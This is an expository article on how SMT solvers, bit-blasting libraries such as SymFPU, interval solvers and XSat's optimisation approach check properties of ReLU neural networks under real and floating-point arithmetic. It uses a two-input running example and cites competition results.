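# SMT and floating-point constraint solvers for checking neural networks

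## Neural networks, their properties and floating-point numbers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using constants learned from data instead of set by a programmer. Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about such a function for every input in some set. Testing can't do this, because each test runs one input and even a small image has far more possible variants than anyone could run. A verification tool instead encodes the question as a logical formula over numbers, such as "some input in this region makes the network give a forbidden output". A solver then either finds numbers that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

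Many of these solvers are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. A "theory" here is the set of rules for some kind of data, such as real numbers, arrays or machine arithmetic. The choice of theory matters a good deal for neural networks, because they are defined with real numbers but usually run on chips that use floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of bits, so most operations round their results. Most proofs are about the network as defined with real numbers.

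### Networks

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input vector x to f(Ax + b). A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer takes the previous one's output as its input. Ax + b is an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by constants and adds constants. A composition of affine maps is also affine, so any nonlinearity in the network must come from the activation functions.

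The usual activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which acts on each entry of its input vector separately. A ReLU has two phases. It is active when its input t is positive, and outputs t. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the phase of every ReLU is known, the network reduces to a single affine map. A network with n ReLUs is therefore piecewise affine, with at most 2ⁿ pieces.

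Even small networks can be hard to interpret. Bollig gives one with three ReLUs that computes the maximum of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(x1, x2) = max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2. A second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so it seems to approximate the maximum, but one cannot tell from the weights how far off it can be on other inputs.

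The running example from here on is smaller still:

N(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 in [0, 1].

The first layer of N has the weight rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no bias, and two ReLUs. The second layer adds their outputs. N therefore computes the distance |x1 − x2|, so every claim about it is easy to check by hand.

### Properties

A property has the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes the two halves as a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition for the network in the running example is that both inputs lie in [0, 1], the postcondition N ≤ 1 gives a true property, because two numbers in that interval differ by at most 1. The postcondition N ≤ 0.9 gives a false property, because the output at (1, 0) is 1.

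Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. It is defined for one input c, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a small radius ε. The network is locally robust at c if it gives the same class as c to every input x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, c is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. A classifier has one output per class and the largest output wins, so for a network that tells cats from dogs, the postcondition on a picture of a cat is y_cat > y_dog. Because the property is local, a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

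Robustness is appealing partly because it can be specified without defining what a cat is. Nobody can fully specify "recognises cats correctly", and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. More specific properties take domain knowledge. Albarghouthi cites one for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 (the lowest score wins). Other properties, such as monotonicity and fairness, compare two runs of a network. Monotonicity can require that a bigger house not get a lower predicted price, and Bollig's version of fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. Albarghouthi sides with those who think that specification is harder than verification. That caution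 applies to everything that follows, since a proof is only as useful as the property it proves.

### Queries and their answers

A property is a claim about all inputs, while a solver looks for one assignment of numbers. The bridge is negation. The formula that goes to the solver, the query, joins the precondition, a description of the network and the *opposite* of the postcondition. For N ≤ 1 the query in full is

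```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
t1 = x1 − x2,   t2 = x2 − x1
t1 > 0 → r1 = t1,   t1 ≤ 0 → r1 = 0
t2 > 0 → r2 = t2,   t2 ≤ 0 → r2 = 0
y = r1 + r2
y > 1
```

All the conditions must hold at once, and the arrow means "if … then". The variables t1 and t2 are the inputs of the two ReLUs, r1 and r2 are their outputs, and y is the output of the network. For N ≤ 0.9 the query is

```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
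t1 = x1 − x2,   t2 = x2 − x1
t1 > 0 → r1 = t1,   t1 ≤ 0 → r1 = 0
t2 > 0 → r2 = t2,   t2 ≤ 0 → r2 = 0
y = r1 + r2
y > 0.9
```

A solver returns one of three answers. *Sat* (satisfiable) means that it found an assignment that makes the query true. Because the query states the negation of the property, the input part of that assignment is a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. *Unsat* means that no such assignment exists, so the property holds. *Unknown* means that the solver could not decide, perhaps because it ran out of time.

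Here the query for N ≤ 1 is unsat and the query for N ≤ 0.9 is sat. For the second query, the solver may return (1, 0), (0, 0.95) or any other pair whose values differ by more than 0.9.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query in its class. Soundness is relative to a version of the network, either the function over exact real numbers (the real-number network) or the function as a machine computes it with rounding (the deployed network). A verifier can be sound for the real-number network and unsound for the deployed one.

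The running network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. A verifier that only computes ranges correctly finds that x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so r1 lies in [0, 1]. The same holds for r2, so y lies in [0, 2], which proves N ≤ 2. But the verifier has to answer unknown for N ≤ 1, because the ranges don't record that r1 and r2 are never both positive. Random testing is incomplete in the opposite direction. It may find a counterexample to N ≤ 0.9, but no number of samples that satisfy N ≤ 1 proves that bound.

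Bollig proves that any ReLU network over the real numbers can be translated in polynomial time into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. Bollig also proves that an algorithm can decide every formula of this logic. In the worst case, however, the running time seems bound to grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Other activation functions fall outside linear arithmetic. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth S-shaped curve, which Albarghouthi covers with boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything between 0.5 and about 0.73. The boxes contain the curve, so an unsat result still proves the property. A sat result is inconclusive, because the solver may have picked a point in a box that is not on the curve. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.7311, so a box that stopped at exactly 0.73 would miss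 part of the curve and make the encoding unsound.

### How an SMT solver works

The Boolean core of most SMT solvers goes back to the DPLL procedure of the early 1960s (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland). DPLL looks for truth values that make every clause in a formula true. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is an atom (a statement that is either true or false) or its negation. The procedure guesses a truth value for an atom and works out the consequences. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. If a clause becomes false, the procedure undoes a guess and tries the opposite value.

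*Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes DPLL(T), which handles numbers by adding a solver for the theory T to the Boolean search. The search treats each atom, such as t1 > 0, as an opaque symbol and chooses which atoms are true. The theory solver then checks whether any numbers fit that choice. Its input is always a list of conditions with no "or", so for linear real arithmetic it can use the simplex algorithm from linear programming. If no numbers fit, the theory solver returns a new clause that rules out the conflict, and the search adds this clause to the formula and continues.

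On the query for N ≤ 1 a run could go as follows.

1. The search guesses t1 > 0, which forces r1 = t1. It then guesses t2 > 0, which forces r2 = t2. As pure logic this is fine. The theory solver notices that t1 + t2 = 0, so the two can't both be positive, and the search learns the clause "t1 ≤ 0 or t2 ≤ 0".
2. Back at the guess t1 > 0, the learned clause forces t2 ≤ 0 and hence r2 = 0. Now y = x1 − x2, and y > 1 clashes with x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0. The guess t1 > 0 is dead.
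3. So t1 ≤ 0 and r1 = 0. The search guesses t2 > 0, which gives y = x2 − x1 and the mirror image of the same clash.
4. That leaves t2 ≤ 0, where y = 0. This clashes with y > 1 too, there is no guess left to take back, and the answer is unsat.

The run is shorter on the query for N ≤ 0.9. Step 1 is identical, but in step 2 the condition x1 − x2 > 0.9 can be satisfied. The theory solver finds values such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the answer is sat.

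With two ReLUs, the learned clause saves almost no work, and the run visits all four combinations of phases. The clause is more useful in larger formulas. If the network had 30 further ReLUs, the clause from step 1 would rule out the case where t1 and t2 are both positive, and with it all 2³⁰ combinations of the other ReLUs' phases. This works only if the clause is short. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that a solver could negate its entire current assignment, but the resulting clause might have thousands of literals and would exclude almost nothing beyond that assignment.

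They also stress theory propagation, in which the theory solver passes on consequences before a clash occurs. For example, it can derive t2 ≤ 0 from t1 > 0, which prevents the wrong guess in step 1. For formulas made of atoms like a − b ≤ k, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues report that propagating every possible consequence usually made their solver faster by several orders of magnitude. They tested it on industrial verification problems from the early 2000s, well before solvers were applied to large neural networks, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

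Trusting an unsat answer requires trusting the search that produced it. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (Dijkstra and Ahrens, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a rule-based version of DPLL always terminates with the right answer, and derives a working solver from that proof. The proof covers the Boolean part of SMT solving, but the theory solver and the translation of the network into a formula need separate correctness arguments.

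### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point numbers are the most common way for computers to approximate real numbers, as Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) note in *Floating-point arithmetic*. Nearly all hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard. Its 32-bit format, binary32, stores a number as a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent field e and a 23-bit fraction field f, which holds the digits of the significand after the leading 1. The fields have these meanings:

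| Exponent field e | Fraction field f | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 254 | any | ±(1 + f/2²³) × 2^(e − 127) |
| 0 | 0 | +0 or −0 |
| 0 | not 0 | ±(f/2²³) × 2⁻¹²⁶ (a subnormal number) |
| 255 | 0 | +∞ or −∞ |
| 255 | not 0 | NaN, "not a number" |

The 64-bit format, binary64, works the same way with 11 exponent bits and 52 fraction bits.

Most real numbers have no exact binary32 form. For example, the nearest binary32 number to 0.9 is about 0.899999976. Addition and multiplication return the exact result rounded to a number the format can hold. By default, this is the nearest one, or the one whose last bit is 0 if there is a tie. Results with a magnitude beyond roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ become infinite. Operations with no sensible result, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞, give NaN (not a number).

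These special values are a nuisance for anyone writing a solver. Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019), in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, count up to 125 cases for a single addition: five classes of number for each operand, times five rounding modes. SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, has a theory of floating-point numbers that makes the rounding mode an explicit argument of addition and keeps just one NaN per format. NaN also upsets the negation trick. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so if y is NaN then y ≤ 1 and y > 1 are both false. A query that ends in y > 1 would miss a network that outputs NaN, whereas one that ends in "not y ≤ 1" would catch it. (The running network can't produce NaN on [0, 1].)

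The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers is one unit in the last place (ULP), and it grows with the size of the numbers. In binary32 it is 2⁻²³ just above 1 and 2 just above 2²⁴. The ULP distance between two floating-point numbers is the number of steps from one to the other. Brain and colleagues explain that the exponent is stored with an offset (the 127 in the table), which makes the order of the bit patterns agree with the order of the numbers. This makes the distance between two positive numbers easy to compute by reading the 32 bits of each as an integer and subtracting. Negative numbers need a small adjustment. The distance from 1 to 2 is 8,388,608 steps, and from 0 to 1 it is 1,065,353,216.

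The deployed version of the running network therefore has finitely many inputs, about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A computer could in principle try them all, but at a billion pairs per second this would take about 36 years, even though the network has only two inputs.

Rounding after every step also breaks laws of algebra such as the associativity of addition, so the grouping of a sum can change its value. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in binary32 gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between the neighbouring values 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the tie rounds to 2²⁴. Doing the subtraction first and adding the 1 last gives 1. Binary64 can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and gives 1 in either order, but it has the same problem when 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴.

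Each neuron adds up a long list of products, and different chips and software libraries may add them in different orders. The same weights can therefore give slightly different functions on different machines, and a proof about the real-number network need not hold for any of them. For the running example, both answers happen to hold in floating-point arithmetic too. The exact difference of two numbers in [0, 1] is at most 1, and rounding can't push it past 1 because 1 is a binary32 number, while the arithmetic at (1, 0) is exact.

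Which version of the network a query is about should really be part of the query, and for a long time it was not. The solvers that enter the field's annual competition read queries in a language with the name VNN-LIB, and version 1.0 had no way to state the number type. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) repair this in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. In the new version the network itself stays in a separate file, and the query for N ≤ 1 comes out, after a line with the version number, as

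```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

If `float32` replaces `real`, the same lines specify a property of rounded arithmetic. Roy and colleagues treat `real` as explicit permission for the solver to give an answer that may be wrong about the network as it runs. They did not declare solvers that reason over real numbers non-compliant, because too many existing tools work that way. The tools do so mainly to save computation. Albarghouthi notes that machine arithmetic, although finite, in practice takes solvers more computation than linear real arithmetic.

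## Deciding floating-point formulas bit by bit, from 2010

Trying every input is infeasible even for the running network, so most exact solvers for floating-point formulas use bit-blasting. They translate the arithmetic into a Boolean circuit on individual bits and pass the circuit to a SAT solver, which handles purely Boolean formulas. The answers apply to the deployed network rather than its real-number version, but the formulas get very large.

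### Floating-point arithmetic as a theory

Solvers can share queries only if they give every operation the same meaning, and the IEEE 754 standard is a poor basis for this. Brain, Tinelli and colleagues (2015), in *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic*, note that the standard consists of 70 pages of natural language and defines no logical symbols. Earlier formalisations, mostly for interactive theorem provers, described the arithmetic with long lists of axioms. In a proposal to the SMT workshop in Edinburgh in July 2010, Philipp Rümmer and Thomas Wahl instead specified the set of floating-point numbers and its operations directly as a mathematical structure, so each solver can use whatever procedure is fastest. After several rounds of comments, Tinelli and Brain (2014), in *FloatingPoint*, produced the version in use today, and SMT-LIB added it to its theories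 in May 2014.

Addition in this theory has the definition

add(m, f, g) = round(m, v(f) + v(g)),

where v(f) is the real number that f represents and m is one of five rounding modes. The other arithmetic operations follow the same pattern, with separate rules for infinities and NaN. The theory has a type for every choice of exponent and significand length. It therefore also covers formats outside IEEE 754, such as bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. At the SMT Workshop in July 2026, Norrman and Weber presented a version for SMT-LIB 3 in which the size of the format can itself be symbolic.

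The fragment that matters most for networks is QF_FP. SMT-LIB's *Logics* uses QF for "quantifier-free" and FP for the floating-point theory. A QF_FP formula joins comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The compared terms may use the four basic operations, square root, remainder, minimum, maximum and fused multiply-add, which computes x·y + z with a single rounding. A ReLU network fits in QF_FP because it needs only these operations. QF_FP has no exponential function, so a sigmoid network fits only if someone writes out the arithmetic that the software library uses to compute the exponential.

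For the running network in binary32, the query for N ≤ 1 is

```
(set-logic QF_FP)
(define-fun zero () Float32 (_ +zero 8 24))
(define-fun one () Float32
  (fp #b0 #b01111111 #b00000000000000000000000))
(declare-const x1 Float32)
(declare-const x2 Float32)
(assert (and (fp.leq zero x1) (fp.leq x1 one)))
(assert (and (fp.leq zero x2) (fp.leq x2 one)))
(define-fun t1 () Float32 (fp.sub RNE x1 x2))
(define-fun t2 () Float32 (fp.sub RNE x2 x1))
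(define-fun r1 () Float32 (ite (fp.gt t1 zero) t1 zero))
(define-fun r2 () Float32 (ite (fp.gt t2 zero) t2 zero))
(define-fun y () Float32 (fp.add RNE r1 r2))
(assert (not (fp.leq y one)))
(check-sat)
```

RNE is the default rounding mode, and `ite` means "if … then … else". The last assertion is "not y ≤ 1" instead of y > 1 so that it also holds when y is NaN. The query doesn't use the built-in maximum because IEEE 754 allows either −0 or +0 as the maximum of the two zeros. According to Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, two arithmetic units in the same Intel processors give different results here, so the theory doesn't specify which zero to return.

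### One addition as a circuit

Most encodings are based on the classical design of a hardware floating-point unit, which Brain and colleagues divide into unpacking, operation, rounding and packing. Adding 3.25 and 0.6875 in a format with 4 exponent bits (offset 7) and 4 significand bits illustrates these steps. The exact sum is 3.9375.

1. Unpack. The stored bits of 3.25 are 0 1000 101. The circuit separates the fields, subtracts the offset from the exponent and restores the hidden leading 1, which gives 1.101 × 2¹ in binary. In the same way 0.6875, stored as 0 0110 011, becomes 1.011 × 2⁻¹.
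2. Align. The exponents differ by 2, so the circuit shifts the smaller number's significand two places to the right, to 0.01011.
3. Add. The sum of 1.10100 and 0.01011 is 1.11111.
4. Normalise. Here the leading 1 is already in front of the point. In 3.25 − 3 the significands would leave 0.001, and the circuit would have to shift the result three places to the left and lower the exponent by 3.
5. Round. Four bits fit, 1.111. The first bit after them (the guard bit) is 1, and so is the OR of all the later ones (the sticky bit). The exact sum is therefore more than halfway to the next number up. Rounding up gives 10.000, which the circuit rewrites as 1.000 × 2².
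6. Handle special values and pack. The result is 0 1001 000, or 4. If an input is NaN or infinite, the circuit throws away the computed bits and outputs a fixed pattern, and it does the same if the result overflows to infinity.

A processor runs such a circuit forwards on known bits. In a query most of the bits are unknown, so the formula has to contain every case. The shifter in step 2 has to allow for every difference between the exponents, and step 4 has to allow for a leading 1 in any position, although large cancellations are rare. Each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, c = (a and b) becomes "a or not c", "b or not c" and "c or not a or not b". The SAT solver can reason through these clauses from the output back to the inputs as well as forwards.

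### How large the circuits get

Multiplication has no alignment step, but it needs a large circuit. The exact product of two 24-bit significands has up to 48 bits. Schoolbook multiplication needs 24 × 24 = 576 AND gates for the partial products, plus about 550 one-bit adders of five gates each to sum them, or about 3,300 gates altogether. Exponents, rounding and subnormal numbers bring the total to perhaps 4,000. A binary32 adder takes something like 1,500 gates, more than half of them in the two shifters. These counts are rough, and actual encodings could easily differ by a factor of two. The multiplier grows with the square of the significand length, so multiplying the significands alone takes around 16,000 gates in binary64.

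A neuron with 100 inputs performs 100 multiplications and 100 additions, counting the bias, which take about 550,000 gates. With one variable and three or four clauses per gate, the SAT solver gets roughly half a million variables and two million clauses. Because the weights are constants, a solver can drop the partial products for the zero bits of each weight. If half the bits are zero, this leaves nearly 400,000 gates, and a layer of 100 such neurons would still have close to 40 million.

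The formula grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but the search can get harder much faster. Each addition takes the rounded result of the one before, so a single bit of the final sum can depend on almost every earlier bit. SAT solvers are also known to struggle with multipliers, even in isolation. Networks with small integer weights and activations avoid most of this circuitry.

### SymFPU

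Bit-blasting of floating-point arithmetic is older than the SMT theory of floating-point arithmetic. Brain and colleagues date the first published encodings to 2006 and name CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, as an early user. The solvers MathSAT, Z3 and SONOLAR later got their own encodings. Brain and colleagues suspected that these encodings copied hardware too closely, since a circuit designed for low latency or low power consumption does not necessarily give a formula that is easy to solve. Their C++ library SymFPU provides encodings designed for solvers, and connecting it to a solver takes 300 to 500 lines of code.

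Its main idea is to keep numbers unpacked. In SymFPU every packed number corresponds to exactly one unpacked number, so packing a result and unpacking it again for the next operation changes nothing, and the library leaves both steps out. In the neuron above, none of the intermediate products and sums would ever need packing. This makes it affordable to use an unpacked format that simplifies the arithmetic:

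- Separate flags mark NaN, infinity and zero. If a flag is set, the solver can settle the result without reasoning about the rest of the circuit.
- The significand always starts with a 1, even for subnormal numbers. The position of the leading 1 is then mostly known in advance, which removes an expensive normalisation before rounding.
- The exponent has no offset, which saves a subtraction in every multiplication.

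SymFPU can also add facts that the circuit already implies but that are hard for a SAT solver to derive. For example, when two numbers of the same sign are added, the exponent of the result is either the larger of the two exponents or one more than that.

Brain and colleagues tested SymFPU inside the solver CVC4 on more than 170,000 benchmarks, with a limit of one minute for most of them. CVC4 solved the most problems in all but two of the eleven benchmark suites. About 96% of the benchmarks came from three suites of small generated or hand-written tests, so the smaller suites are more informative. On 207 problems from a program verifier, CVC4 solved 74.9% and Z3 51.7%. On the 214 problems of the Griggio suite, designed to expose the weaknesses of bit-blasting, CVC4 solved 61.2%, Z3 33.2% and an interval-based version of MathSAT 69.2%. At least one solver succeeded on 89.3% of the Griggio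 problems, so the solvers' strengths differ a lot. None of the suites came from neural networks, so the results are only an indirect guide to how these solvers would perform on neural network problems.

Results from the same project are a reason for caution about unsat answers. Brain and colleagues tested SymFPU against independent solvers, processors from several manufacturers and a deliberately simple arithmetic library that they wrote as a reference. They found tens of thousands of wrong answers, caused by hundreds of bugs, across all existing solvers. They say that these tests are not a complete correctness argument for SymFPU either.

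### Reasoning with intervals

Bit-blasting can make an easy problem hard. The standard example is the query

x in [0, 10],   y = x⁵,   y > 10⁵.

A person can tell at once that the query is unsat. If x is at most 10, then x² is at most 100, x³ at most 1,000, and so on up to 100,000. Rounding preserves these bounds because it never reverses the order of two numbers and each bound is itself a floating-point number. An interval solver tracks these ranges and refutes the query in a fraction of a second. When the example was published, Z3 took 16 minutes with its bit-vector encoding, which obscures the bounds in a chain of multipliers.

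Ranges alone are incomplete, as the running network showed, so an interval solver also has to split cases. Haller, Griggio, Brain and Kroening, in *Deciding Floating-Point Logic with Systematic Abstraction* (2012), combined splitting with the clause learning of SAT solvers. The literals are now bounds such as x1 ≤ 0.5, and a guess cuts a range in two. On the query for N ≤ 1, a run could go like this:

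1. The initial ranges put y in [0, 2], which does not contradict y > 1. The solver guesses x1 ≤ 0.5 and then x2 ≤ 0.5. Both ReLU inputs now lie in [−0.5, 0.5], so y is at most 1. The solver learns the clause "x1 > 0.5 or x2 > 0.5".
2. With x1 ≤ 0.5 still in place, the clause forces x2 > 0.5. Then x1 − x2 is negative, r1 is 0 and y is again at most 1. Since only the guess x1 ≤ 0.5 is to blame, the solver learns x1 > 0.5.
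3. It tries x2 ≤ 0.5 and then x2 > 0.5. Both fail for the same kind of reason, and the answer is unsat.

Four boxes are enough here, but a small change to the query makes the method impractical. Suppose the query requires x1 = x2 and y > 0. This is unsat because both differences are zero. But on a box with sides of width h, intervals only bound y above by 2h, so a solver that uses intervals alone has to split until each box contains a single number, which produces more than a billion cases. More generally, Brain and colleagues describe interval methods as quick on "large but easy" problems but weak when the relations between variables matter.

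The French solver COLIBRI therefore also tracks bounds on the differences between variables. Bobot, Ait-El-Hara and Junke (2026) describe its successor, *colibri2*, which propagates unions of intervals forwards and backwards through each operation. It also translates floating-point operations into linear conditions on real numbers, which it can pass to a simplex solver. Unlike the method of Haller and colleagues, colibri2 does no learning. The interval-based MathSAT gave two wrong answers in Brain and colleagues' tests, so solvers that avoid circuits can still have bugs.

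### Solving a smaller problem first

Zeljić, Wintersteiger and Rümmer (2014) kept bit-blasting but first replaced binary32 with a format of only a few bits, which makes the query much smaller. If the smaller query is sat, their method uses the solution as a starting point for one in binary32 and checks the result with full precision. If the check fails, it adds bits to the operations that seem responsible and tries again. Four significand bits are enough to find a counterexample to the false property N ≤ 0.9, because that format contains the input (0.9375, 0), on which the network outputs 0.9375 in both the small format and binary32.

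An unsat answer in a small format does not prove that the formula is unsat in binary32, because the small format contains fewer numbers and rounds differently. The solver has to keep adding bits, in the worst case until it reaches the original query, so the method probably helps mostly with finding counterexamples. UppSAT, which Zeljić and colleagues presented in 2018, generalises the method into a framework where users can choose the approximation (smaller floating-point numbers, fixed-point numbers or real numbers) and the underlying solver.

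Small formats had mixed results in Brain and colleagues' experiments. Z3 with small formats solved 46.3% of the Griggio suite, against 33.2% for ordinary Z3, but only 42.0% of the 207 problems from the program verifier, against 51.7%. XSat's numerical search goes further in the same direction and usually forgoes proofs of unsat.

### The solvers in competition

SMT-COMP, the annual competition of SMT solvers, has had a QF_FP division since 2015. That year's benchmarks were too easy to be of much use. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP division* credit Z3 with 34,410 of 34,413, and none of the benchmarks counted as industrial. The 2025 selection was smaller and far harder, with 275 benchmarks and a limit of 20 minutes for each. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) give these figures:

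| Solver | Solved | Sat | Unsat | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwuzla | 255 | 140 | 115 | 197 |
| COLIBRI | 232 | 133 | 99 | 220 |
| cvc5 | 230 | 139 | 91 | 158 |
| colibri2 | 199 | 117 | 82 | 175 |
| Z3-Owl | 173 | 104 | 69 | 70 |
| Z3-Owl's base version | 139 | 82 | 57 | 45 |

No solver gave a wrong answer. Bitwuzla and cvc5, the successor of CVC4, both bit-blast with SymFPU, yet they finished 25 benchmarks apart, so the rest of the solver clearly matters a good deal. COLIBRI led at 24 seconds but solved only 12 more benchmarks after that, while Bitwuzla solved another 58. This fits the trade-off between intervals and circuits, in which intervals settle a problem quickly or not at all, while bit-blasting keeps making progress. The order at the top had hardly changed in a year. SMT-COMP's *QF_FP (Single Query Track)* (2024) had Bitwuzla at 252, cvc5 at 232 and COLIBRI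 at 229.

Z3 took part only through Z3-Owl, a modified version, and the base version of Z3 that Z3-Owl was built on. MathSAT did not enter QF_FP, but in 2025 it ran as the back end of another tool, UltimateEliminator, on formulas that mix quantifiers, bit-vectors and floating-point numbers. The pair solved 25 of those 208 benchmarks and Bitwuzla solved 194, according to SMT-COMP's *BVFP (Single Query Track)* (2025). This is weak evidence about MathSAT's floating-point solver, because UltimateEliminator's job is to remove the quantifiers first.

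### What an unsat answer covers

If the solver has no bugs, an unsat answer to a QF_FP query is a bit-exact proof about rounded arithmetic. Brain, Tinelli and colleagues built the theory so that its models exactly match conforming IEEE 754 implementations. The proof therefore holds on every conforming machine that performs the same operations in the same order and with the same rounding modes as the query.

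Those conditions are easy to violate without noticing. Many processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once. For example, suppose a ReLU has one input x = 1 + 2⁻¹², weight 1 + 2⁻¹² and bias −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), all exact in binary32. The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. If the machine rounds after the multiplication, the last term is lost, so the ReLU's input is 0 and the ReLU is inactive. With fused multiply-add, the input is 2⁻²⁴ and the ReLU is active. A proof for a query that uses separate multiplication and addition therefore does not cover the fused version, even though both machines follow the standard.

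The order of a sum matters in the same way. There are 15 ways to add four products, counting a + b and b + a as the same, and vastly more for a neuron with 100 inputs. The query fixes one order. If the software library uses another, or replaces subnormal results with zero to save time, the proof doesn't cover the network as it runs on the machine.

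## XSat turns satisfiability into minimisation, 2016

Bit-blasting gives exact answers about rounded arithmetic, but a single large neuron can take hundreds of thousands of gates. *XSat* (Fu and Su, 2016) avoids circuits by turning a formula into a numerical function that is zero at every solution and positive everywhere else, then using a standard optimisation routine to look for a zero. XSat can find solutions quickly, but it can't prove that a formula has none.

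### Representing functions

Fu and Su (2016), in *Mathematical Execution*, a companion paper on software testing, call such a function a representing function. In the case of a formula, a representing function R has to meet three conditions:

1. R(x) ≥ 0 for every assignment x.
2. If R(x) = 0, then x satisfies the formula.
3. If x satisfies the formula, then R(x) = 0.

A formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the minimum of R is 0, and its solutions are then the points where R reaches that minimum. The term comes from Gödel, who in 1931 used functions with the value 0 where a relation holds and 1 where it fails. Such a function meets all three conditions but is useless for a search, because it has the same value at every wrong assignment. XSat needs a function that also tends to shrink as the search gets closer to a solution, which the three conditions don't guarantee.

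The construction starts with single comparisons. Ben Khadra, Stoffel and Kunz, in *goSAT*, a solver built on XSat's ideas, give the following distances, where ULP(a, b) is the ULP distance between a and b:

| Comparison | Distance if true | Distance if false |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | 0 | ULP(a, b) |
| a < b | 0 | ULP(a, b) + 1 |
| a = b | 0 | ULP(a, b) |
| a ≠ b | 0 | 1 |

The strict comparison needs the extra 1 because a < b is false when a and b are equal, although they are 0 steps apart. The rules for ≥ and > are the same with a and b swapped.

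Two rules then combine the distances:

R(A and B) = R(A) + R(B)

R(A or B) = R(A) × R(B)

A sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if every term is 0, and a product is 0 if any factor is 0. Researchers later used similar algebra to define a loss function for training networks.

The translation handles negation by moving each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then flipping it, so "not a < b" becomes a ≥ b. As with negated postconditions, this is incorrect if a or b is NaN, so *parSAT* (Krahl, Güdemann and Wallentowitz, 2025) adds a separate NaN test for flipped comparisons.

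The first ReLU of the running network shows both rules at work. The condition "t1 > 0 → r1 = t1" is the same as "t1 ≤ 0 or r1 = t1", and the other phase can be rewritten in the same way. With d for the distance of a comparison, the ReLU contributes

d(t1 ≤ 0) × d(r1 = t1) + d(t1 > 0) × d(r1 = 0).

Suppose the search tries t1 = 0.5 and r1 = 0.25 in binary32. The second product is 0 because t1 > 0 is true. The first product multiplies the distance from 0.5 to 0, which is 1,056,964,608 steps, by the distance from 0.25 to 0.5, which is 8,388,608 steps, so the ReLU adds about 8.9 × 10¹⁵ to R. If r1 is 0.5 instead, the ReLU adds nothing.

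### Why XSat counts in ULPs

The more obvious distance for a = b, (a − b)², which Fu and Su use in their introductory examples about real numbers, isn't safe in machine arithmetic. For the condition x = 0 and the candidate x = 10⁻²⁰⁰ in binary64, the square is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for binary64 and rounds to 0, so the solver would accept a wrong solution. ULP distances avoid this because they are whole numbers. A false comparison has a distance of at least 1, and no sum or product of such distances can round to 0. Fu and Su explain that XSat works with the binary form of the numbers to keep floating-point arithmetic out of the distances.

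XSat accepts only an R of exactly zero, while some later solvers accept any R below a small tolerance. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, Fu and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of the formula "x > 0 and x ≤ 10⁻¹⁶⁰", for which a solver with a tolerance may wrongly return a number that is only close to 0.

### The formula as a program

XSat writes R as a C program, compiles it and loads it into Python. For the query N ≥ 0.9, which looks for a violation of the property N < 0.9, a simplified version is

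```
double le(float a, float b) { return a <= b ? 0 : ulp(a, b); }

double R(float x1, float x2) {
  float t1 = x1 - x2, t2 = x2 - x1;
  float r1 = t1 > 0 ? t1 : 0;
  float r2 = t2 > 0 ? t2 : 0;
  float y = r1 + r2;
  return le(0, x1) + le(x1, 1) + le(0, x2) + le(x2, 1)
       + le(0.9f, y);
}
```

The first four terms keep the inputs in [0, 1], and the last one measures how far the output is from 0.9. The optimiser treats R as a black box, choosing inputs and using only the resulting values. The processor's floating-point unit does all the rounding, so the solver needs no model of alignment, normalisation or sticky bits.

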